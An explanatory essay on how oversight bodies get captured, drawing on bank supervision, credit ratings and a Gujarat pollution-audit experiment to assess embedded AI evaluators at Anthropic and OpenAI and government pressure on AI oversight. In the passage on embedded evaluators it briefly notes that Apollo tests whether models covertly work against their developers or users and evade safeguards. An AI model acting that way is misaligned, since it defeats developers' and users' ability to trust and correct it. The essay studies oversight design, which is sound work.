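The idea that small units of government are easier to capture goes back at least to the *Federalist Papers* of the 1780s. Bardhan and Mookherjee examined it in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, using a model of elections between two parties. Informed voters compare the parties' policies, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. A lobby of rich citizens offers each party campaign money that depends on the policies it adopts.

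The model gives the same amount of capture at the local and national levels if all districts are identical, and if voters are as well informed and the lobby as well organised in local elections as in national ones. In the model, therefore, small size does not by itself change the amount of capture.

Some differences between local and national politics can make local capture worse. Voters may know less about local politics because the media cover it less, and a small local elite may find it easier to organise. Other differences have the opposite effect. Local election results can be harder to predict, which gives a lobby less reason to fund the leading party's campaign. National parties can also move money to the districts where it sways the most voters, so each donation is worth more to them. Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory could not settle which level of government is easier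 to capture and that researchers would have to study particular cases.

Their model is about elected governments, so it applies only loosely to AI evaluators. The biggest disadvantage for small evaluators is probably that they get less public attention. Journalists are more likely to notice if the EU's AI Office softens a finding than if a little-known non-profit does. The model's better-organised local elite has no real equivalent in AI oversight, because the same few companies deal with every evaluator.

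### What happened when Europe centralised bank supervision

Banking provides direct evidence on how overseers behave. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervising about 130 large euro-area banks from national authorities, which continued to supervise smaller banks. The rules on how much capital a bank must hold did not depend on who supervised it. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) used this change in *Supranational Supervision* to test whether the ECB applied those rules differently from the national authorities.

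A bank has to fund part of its lending with its own capital so that it can absorb losses, and it needs more for riskier loans. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as €50 million, so a bank that must hold 10.5 per cent needs €5.25 million of capital for it. Large banks estimate these weights with their own models. Supervisors check the models and can order changes, so a lenient supervisor can save a bank a lot of money by accepting a low estimate.

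Haselmann and colleagues studied 43 German banks that used such models, 29 of which moved to ECB supervision. They looked at companies that borrowed from both a bank that moved and one that did not. A change in a company's finances should have affected both banks' estimates, so if only the banks that moved raised theirs, the new supervisor was the likely reason.

After the change, the risk weights of the banks under the ECB rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those of the other banks. That would raise the capital required for the €100 million loan from €5.25 million to about €6 million. Losses on these loans did not change relative to the other banks' losses, which suggests the ECB was demanding more capital for the same risk.

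The banks that moved were much bigger than those that stayed, so size might have explained the result. The ECB's supervisory teams included national officials, in proportions that depended partly on where a bank had subsidiaries. This variation allowed a comparison among banks of similar size and complexity, and those with a smaller share of domestic supervisors also reported higher risk weights after the change.

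Before the ECB took over, the German authorities appear to have favoured larger banks. These banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, yet their loss rates were 0.6 percentage points higher. Both gaps disappeared under the ECB. Haselmann and colleagues also checked whether the German authorities had favoured troubled banks, perhaps to protect the local economy, and found no sign of it. They concluded that the supervisors had been serving their own interests, since large banks can offer better jobs and spend more on lobbying.

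The evidence that supervisors favoured the large banks is stronger than the evidence for why they did. Nobody observed supervisors trading leniency for jobs. The large banks may have been better at defending low estimates, which would be influence through expertise rather than personal reward.

The ECB, the more distant supervisor, also seems to have known less than the national authorities. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well the banks' models ranked borrowers by their likelihood of default, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 among banks that stayed with the national authorities, but slipped from 0.63 to 0.61 among the larger banks under the ECB. The ECB had made the larger banks' estimates more cautious, but no better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Those estimates also became more alike, with their spread narrowing by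 6 per cent relative to the other banks.

Stricter supervision of some banks also moved risk to the others. Banks under the ECB cut their lending by about 10 per cent relative to other banks lending to the same firm. They cut it more for risky borrowers, so more of the risky lending moved to banks under the more lenient supervisor. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) used 15 European credit registers and also found that supranational supervision reduced lending to firms with high credit risk.

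This is evidence against leaving each company to an overseer close to it, but it is weaker evidence about having several overseers examine the same company. The reform replaced a national authority with a more distant one and did not reduce the number of independent verdicts on each bank. The German authorities were not small, either. The ECB required the head of each team to come from a different country from the bank, but the team also included officials from the bank's own country who knew it well, so the ECB did not rely on distance alone.

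Colliard (2013), in *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union*, gives a reason to combine local and central supervision. In the model, local supervisors are more lenient, but banks have less reason to hide information from them. Joint supervision can therefore be better than either kind alone, and the central supervisor should have more weight when a bank's failure would do more damage abroad.

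### Which conditions hold for AI

AI companies can cut off an overseer more easily than banks can. A bank cannot refuse to show its models to the ECB, yet the ECB still seems to have lost information. Most AI evaluators depend on voluntary access, so a company that dislikes a harsh report can give its next model to another evaluator. The AI Office is in a better position because it can demand access.

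AI oversight may only partly meet the conditions of Laffont and Martimort's argument. One condition may hold quite well, because when several evaluators test the same model and are free to publish, one honest report can make the others' silence almost worthless to the company. But the argument also needs a government that rewards honest reporting. METR's contract with the AI Office is a small step in that direction, since it gives an evaluator income that doesn't come from developers. Elsewhere, the company often controls the reward by deciding who gets access and sometimes by paying for the evaluation.

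The evaluators also have to be independent of one another. They can all become lenient without agreeing to if they hire from the same small group of specialists, who expect to work later for the companies being evaluated. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because there were few credible experts who had no ties to the industry and would not seek a job in it after leaving government.

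The American testing centre has $10 million a year, about one per cent of the cost of one of the "billion-dollar training runs" another interviewee mentioned. Dividing that budget among five new institutes would give each $2 million, and each would probably need more help from the companies it tested. Adding evaluators with their own money, computing power and right of access would be more likely to make capture harder.

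The banking evidence is a reason to keep bodies that can restrict a model at some distance from the company's home government. Wei and colleagues heard that lobbyists in Europe were appealing to national interests to win favourable rules for local AI companies. A French regulator would probably find it harder to act against Mistral than the EU's AI Office would, much as the German authorities seem to have found it harder to be strict with large German banks.

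Having several evaluators can also make capture easier to detect. Haselmann and colleagues found the favouritism in Germany because different banks had rated the same borrowers, and the loan losses showed whose ratings were too low. Evaluators who test the same AI model and publish their results can be compared in a similar way. If one of them regularly rates a company's models as safer than the others do, and users keep finding dangers it missed, it is either incompetent or too close to the company.

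## What happens when companies choose their own evaluator

AI companies choose most of the outside evaluators who test their models. Several recent proposals would go further and create a market where private overseers compete for companies' business. Supporters hope that competition will improve the tests and keep any one interest from controlling them. Critics expect companies to choose the most lenient overseers.

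### Proposals for a market in oversight

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first proposed such a market in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they see two problems with ordinary AI regulation. Legislatures and agencies lack the knowledge to turn their aims into technical rules. If they leave the rules to industry bodies instead, unelected people decide how much risk the public should bear.

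In a regulatory market, the government sets only the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and audits them afterwards. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor compliance and punish violations.

Private regulators could also build new tools. A regulator that oversaw banks, for instance, might automatically sample their transactions and use AI to check them. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and the public sector is unlikely to build them. They also expect private regulators to work in many countries at once, under a licence from each.

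American bills call these private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation for the idea, describes a voluntary version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, where companies that join get a trusted mark and more legal certainty.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who opt in meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires, with a private body checking that they do. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. For example, if a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim would find it harder to win damages from the company. The private body would examine the whole company, including its research practices and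 the models it uses only internally.

Ball considers it essential to authorise several private bodies because nobody yet knows which approach works best. He opposes a central regulator partly because it would adapt too slowly and partly because anyone with a stake in AI could lobby it to change the rules for the whole industry.

A market would only partly remove that chokepoint, since some government office has to grant the licences and can withdraw them. Companies could lobby that office to license a lenient certifier or to keep one in business. They would have less need to lobby the certifiers, because a company that needs only one certificate can look for the most lenient certifier. Adding certifiers then makes a dangerous release more likely. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", so its success depends on how well they work.

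Some of these ideas are already in legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets a state department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. A California bill offering protection from lawsuits failed, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

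### Why the source of the money matters

The AI Frontiers essay objects that in all these schemes the developer would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies it. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and would keep it for five years if its reports were favourable. The evaluator then risks losing $10 million in fees if it fails a model. If it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught passing a dangerous model, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh those fees.

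A government could penalize an evaluator heavily by revoking its licence, but it would first have to discover the mistake. Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on audits of outcomes, which suit harms that happen often. Self-driving cars, for example, crash often enough for officials to compare the records of two private regulators. But a model that could help start a pandemic might cause no harm for years, and in that time a careless regulator's record would look as good as a careful one's.

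Companies that issue bonds have similarly paid credit rating agencies for decades to rate how likely the companies are to repay their debts. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch as a third large agency alongside Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default, the opposite of what supporters of competition would hope for. Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might explain part of the change.

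Other research on ratings suggests that who pays an agency affects its ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business to lose. The paper also cites Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

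### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay their auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

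The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But auditors competed on price, and a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

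All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions entered the two-year experiment. A lottery placed half of the plants in each region under new rules, while the others continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the one it got.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a modest profit.
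- An independent technical agency repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

The agency also made surprise visits to a sample of the plants still under the old system, so the researchers could check those auditors' reports. In 29 per cent of cases, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the real one was above it. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in a plant's smoke), when 59 per cent were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

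The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at all the plants. Plants under the new rules had cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

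Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A separate analysis, which did not rely on the lottery, suggested that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Pollution is easier to check than the safety of an AI model, because honest teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, while honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to share among its auditors, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models and few evaluators have the skills to test them. The Gujarat regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the rules, but most AI evaluators are not backed by a regulator with such powers.

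Still, much of the Gujarat scheme could work for AI. Even with only three or four qualified evaluators, a lottery would prevent a developer from dropping one that had criticised it. A second team could repeat a fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, though giving more people access would add some security risk. Companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing, regardless of what the evaluators found.

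### Making insurers bear the loss

The AI Frontiers essay proposes a different remedy, compulsory liability insurance. Developers would still shop around, but insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of damage and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay it all. Leaving aside costs and profit, it would charge $10 million a year. If the true chance is 3 per cent, it will lose an average of $20 million a year, whereas a certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

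Insurers can also have more reason than their customers to pay for safety. A post by the research institute LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to consider that benefit, whereas a company that insures the whole street would have to pay for any house that burned. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers could gain from safety research that no single developer would fund.

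This incentive is weakest for rare disasters. An insurer that ignores a disaster with a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a decade without paying for it. It also cannot lose more than its own capital, however large the damage.

Insurers may not want the business either. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that they are drafting exclusions for AI and lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. It recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the American law on nuclear accidents. A backstop might bring insurers back, but they would then have less to lose from the worst disasters. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, so it does not treat insurance as a replacement for them.

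### Who chooses and pays the evaluators now

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. People who work inside a company on these terms are called embedded evaluators. Both companies have since chosen the organisations that send these evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says that money from a common pool or a government would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

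A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, including owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but it is also Anthropic's customer and business partner, which gives it several reasons to stay on good terms.

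The same announcement said that staff from the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR has fewer commercial ties to Anthropic, so it is a better test of whether an evaluator can be independent of the company that chose it.

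On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce and Goodfire study the inner workings and behaviour of models. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

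An evaluator that refuses a fee avoids one of the conflicts found in Gujarat, but it may still want the company to invite it back. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the group hopes to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, on terms it and the company have yet to settle. A non-profit that takes no fee still has something to lose if its reputation and research depend on seeing unreleased models.

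Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Work like this may make models safer, but it is a weak check on the company.

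The four organisations mostly examine different things, so they do not provide four checks for the same danger. Apollo looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers, Transluce reviews the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR's work overlaps with Apollo's, so one might catch what the other misses.

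### What the evaluators can see

METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the training run they agreed on. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many records of earlier tests. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

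Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee could hardly use this route to report a problem without the company knowing.

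Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The dispute had escalated by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo complained OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

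A plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor by threatening to hire another. An AI developer can instead keep the same evaluator and limit its access, so assigning evaluators at random would not be enough. The evaluator would also need a right of access that the developer could not narrow during the evaluation.

### Who controls what they publish

Evaluators' rights to publish have improved over the past year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts OpenAI used at the time. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers and said that no payment depended on the results.

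Under the new agreements, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, do not allow OpenAI to demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

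Both evaluators are allowed to say publicly when these limits affect their conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. This protection is useful because a company that hides an embarrassing result risks readers learning that it hid something. But readers still cannot tell whether the missing evidence was a trade secret or a sign of danger.

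METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much a company can remove from an evaluator's report. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

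METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. Still, a company's chosen evaluator can evidently publish findings that cause the company trouble. NPR writes that the report raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation.

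The table compares Transluce's terms with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new rules | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | A lottery | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing |
| Who repeats the tests | Nobody, as a rule | An independent agency, for a fifth of readings | The published terms name nobody |
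| Who gets the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | OpenAI and its foundation's safety committee |

Even under Gujarat's corrupted system, the regulator received the full report. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but not a public authority. If a government body also received such reports in confidence, companies could protect their trade secrets without keeping the evidence from everyone who might act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

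### The White House Accord

The federal government has begun to ask for outside auditors too. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

Anthropic cited this pledge when it announced METR's access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and finds this claim plausible. If the White House agrees, a company will be able to keep its pledge by using evaluators it picked, on terms it negotiated with them.

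## Pressure from a government in power

The government can also influence AI oversight, because the White House has a say in whether companies have kept to the Accord. The government may want to get a favoured company's model on the market or punish a company that has criticised it. It also has stronger means of influence than a company does, since it can dismiss officials, withhold money and prosecute people.

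The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether authority spread across many bodies can withstand pressure from a government in power. President Donald Trump's administration had spent nearly two years trying to gain more control over elections, which the states run. Yet tens of millions of people voted without major disruption from federal interference, as Wang and Parks reported in *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026).

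### Demands for voter rolls

The Justice Department asked states for their complete voter rolls, including birth dates, home addresses and driver's licence or partial Social Security numbers. It said it wanted to check that the rolls were accurate. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its Civil Rights Division, said it needed them to "do our duty to protect American citizens from vote dilution". At least 16 states handed over their rolls, according to *Alaska first state to quit Trump DOJ voter data deal* (Hanson, 2026). The department sued 30 states that refused, along with Washington, D.C.

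The Justice Department lost nearly every voter data lawsuit that reached a ruling. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* counted 26 final rulings by 16 October, with four suits undecided and one settled. In *Federalism Saved Us* (2026), the legal commentator Olson describes 26 defeats in a row, and Hanson counted 28 dismissals by late November. In June, a federal appeals court also rejected the demand for Michigan's voter roll (Harding, *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*, 2026).

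The department's first seven suits relied on federal laws that require states to keep accurate voter lists, but judges found that those laws give the federal government little power to enforce them. The next 19 relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which lets the attorney general inspect certain election records, for example to investigate practices that kept Black voters off the rolls. Judges ruled that the act covers registration documents but not lists that states compile themselves. They also found that the department had not explained why it needed the lists.

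Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the 26 judges, and Trump had appointed eight of those 12. When judges with such different backgrounds all agree, the law is probably clear, and a single national court might well have ruled the same way. The states' legal right to refuse therefore explains the rulings better than the number of courts does.

That right protected only the voters whose states used it. Alaska signed an agreement in December 2025 to remove any voters the department identified as ineligible, within 45 days of being told. The state says the department identified none in 11 months. Alaska ended the agreement on 23 November and told the department to destroy the data, but the agreement allows some confidential records to stay in an archive.

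In October a federal judge had struck down the national policy behind such agreements. CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* describes the policy as a plan to check state voter rolls against immigration databases and press states to remove voters. The judge did not order the Justice Department to delete the voter data it already had, and the department has appealed.

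The failure was partial, as is usual when power is divided among many bodies. About a third of the states gave up their voters' data, and most of the others did not.

### Mail ballots

In March 2026 Trump ordered the Postal Service to adopt a rule limiting delivery of election mail to people whom states had identified as eligible voters. The order cited an "unavoidable duty" to make election mail more secure. Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026) reports the administration's legal argument that states choose to use the federal mail and so cannot claim an exemption from its rules on envelopes and addresses.

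California, 22 other states and Washington, D.C. sued, arguing that nobody could put the rule into practice in time and that any federal mistake would deprive lawful voters of their vote. A federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the rule, and on 14 September the Supreme Court refused to lift the suspension.

The Court said only that the government was unlikely to succeed, and it left the lawsuit to continue. Olson's statement that the Court struck the scheme down therefore goes too far. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule might be lawful but objected to introducing it so close to an election. Two other justices would have let it take effect. A similar rule introduced well before the 2028 election would at least avoid Kavanaugh's objection.

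The case also shows how thousands of separate offices can depend on one organisation. They all send ballots through the Postal Service, whose governors the president appoints. If the Court had allowed the rule, the change would have simultaneously affected every office that uses the mail.

### Voting machines and monitors

Trump and his allies have long claimed that voting machines helped steal elections. Olson argues that they could not ban the machines, because Congress gave the federal government only a modest role in certifying equipment. The federal government has no power to tell states which machines to use or to declare a machine insecure.

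Counties have more trouble keeping out federal investigators. *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the administration seized ballots and machinery from Fulton County, Georgia, in an investigation of the 2020 election. *Sharing the Facts About Federal Interference in the 2026 Election*, by the campaign group States United Democracy Center, lists threats to seize equipment and to send immigration agents to polling places. *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) reports more cautiously that the administration had not explicitly ruled out either step. The administration took neither step. Bauer, who was White House counsel under Barack Obama, says the reasons may emerge only when historians can read the papers.

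The Justice Department can also send monitors to polling places under laws from the civil rights era. Olson reports that it planned to send more than 1,000 monitors, hundreds more than at the previous election. Earlier in the year, a Republican county clerk in Wyoming had complained that monitors at the primaries asked to examine vote-counting machines and ignored state law. But monitors can enter a polling place only with the consent of the people running it, and they cannot give orders there.

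### Warnings of prosecution

In the days before the vote, the administration threatened to prosecute election officials who did not reject ballots from people it had listed as likely noncitizens. The Justice Department also asked the Supreme Court to make California keep 20,000 mail ballots separate while a lawsuit about them continued. The Court refused on the eve of the election, as Gooding reported in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's demand to set aside California ballots* (2026), and no justice recorded a dissent.

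The federal government's lists were unreliable. According to Olson, the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had found 16,000 potentially ineligible voters in Nevada, then cut the number to 185. Bauer writes that a state review reduced the number of noncitizens to zero, and that the Justice Department conceded a "high" error rate in its California list. States could check these claims because they kept their own voter rolls. If the federal government had held the only rolls, its mistakes would have been much harder to expose.

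A threat to prosecute can work even if no court would uphold the charge. *Election Administration in 2026* (Patrick, 2026) reports that 34 per cent of American election offices have no full-time administrator. A part-time clerk who receives such a threat is in a much weaker position than a state government with its own attorney general and staff of lawyers.

### Why the efforts failed

Olson credits federalism, the constitutional division of power between the national government and the states. He argues that if reformers had succeeded in creating a federal agency to run elections, it would have fallen under Trump's control. Trump's firing of Ben Hovland, a commissioner on the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, in 2026 supports this argument. But the commission is so weak that controlling it is of limited use to a president.

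But Olson is imagining a national agency that answers to the president, whereas the House of Commons appoints the head of Elections Canada. How easily a government can capture a central body depends heavily on who can appoint and dismiss its leaders.

The size of the Republican defeat may also explain the calm. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, reported that decisive margins had left little room to challenge the results. Election officials did not know whether their preparations had deterred the administration. Parks (2025), in *How could Trump interfere in the midterms?*, reported that officials of both parties had begun preparing about a year earlier. Bauer adds that some state and local Republicans resisted Trump's plans.

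The columnist Klas (2026), in *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own*, thinks that decentralised elections passed the test, but that the most extreme kinds of interference did not happen largely because the defeat was so decisive. Election officials have long valued clear results, and they jokingly call "Please, let this election not be close" the election administrator's prayer (Votebeat, 2025).

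Courts rejected the demands for voter rolls and suspended the postal rule before anyone knew the result, so the margin cannot explain those defeats, though it may well explain why nobody seized ballots or tried to stop certification afterwards. The midterms are therefore good evidence that divided authority can stop a president from changing the rules before a vote, but weak evidence about what would happen after a close result.

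The 2020 presidential election was closer. About 43,000 more votes for Trump across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would have tied him with Joe Biden in the Electoral College. Trump called Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and asked him to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there, but Raffensperger refused. According to Bodinson, the Justice Department sued Raffensperger in 2026 for Georgia's voter roll and lost that case too (*United States of America v. Raffensperger*).

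That telephone call shows that a close result can cancel much of the advantage of having many offices. A president who needs to change the outcome in only a few states can ignore the officials in all the others.

### Legal power and the number of offices

American election offices could refuse a president's orders because the states have constitutional authority over elections. The number of offices had little to do with these outcomes. If they were all branches of a national ministry, a president could expect them all to follow a single order. The constitutional division of power also stopped the postal rule, although the Postal Service is a single national organisation.

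The work is also less widely spread than the number of offices suggests. Patrick reports that 75 per cent of offices serve 8 per cent of voters, while the 8 per cent of offices in large urban centres serve 75 per cent. Pressure on about 800 of the 10,000 offices could therefore affect three-quarters of voters. In the dispute over voter rolls, each state decided for all its counties, so there were only about 50 decision-makers.

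Having many states did help in court. Each could defend its own case, and 23 of them could share the work of challenging the postal rule. Klas counts at least 34 federal court decisions that blocked or paused the administration's efforts, but says each took an enormous amount of time and money. Small, separate AI evaluators would struggle to pay for even one such case.

The states' protection also depends on Congress. Klas writes that Trump pushed Congress to pass the SAVE Act, a restrictive voting law. If Congress and the president agreed on such laws, they could take away much of the states' freedom to refuse, no matter how many election offices there were.

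### When the local office is captured

Local independence can also protect officials who abuse their power. After an election, a county board usually has to certify the count, formally confirming the totals so the state can declare the winners. Since 2020, boards in a few of the more than 3,000 US counties have refused, often because of unproven suspicions about voting machines.

In November 2020 the two Republicans on the four-member board that certifies elections in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, voted against certifying the results, then changed their votes the same evening. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and they complied by two votes to one.

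Later that year, two of the three supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, let the legal deadline for certifying the election results pass. A judge ordered the board to certify, and it did so the same day. Leaving out the county's votes, about 47,000, could have given a seat in Congress to the candidate who had lost. State prosecutors later charged both supervisors, and one pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

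Courts could act quickly because state laws generally treat certification as a duty, not a judgment about whether the election was sound. A board that suspects fraud can report it, and losing candidates can ask for a recount or go to court, but the board still has to certify. According to Huseman, certification appeared to be going ahead without major resistance the day after the 2026 vote.

These local refusals did little damage because state officials and courts could overrule the counties. But people who wanted to change a result could use the same power if they controlled the state. By Klas's count, 99 election deniers, her term for people who spread baseless claims of election fraud, won office in November 2026, including five governors. Courts therefore need enough independence to restrain a state government as well as a county board.

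An AI evaluator could similarly misuse a veto. If any one of five bodies could permanently block a model, a rival company or a political party could stop a safe model by capturing just one of them. A right of appeal would limit the harm, as long as the court or panel had to rule quickly and the evaluator had to produce its evidence.

### One order can withdraw an AI model

American AI companies have nothing like the states' constitutional authority over elections. In June 2026 the president issued an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export control laws, which restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July.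 OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice. A law that openly required licences could specify which models needed one, what evidence a company had to supply and how it could appeal. When a government uses export controls and private requests instead, a company may struggle to find out what it must do to get permission.

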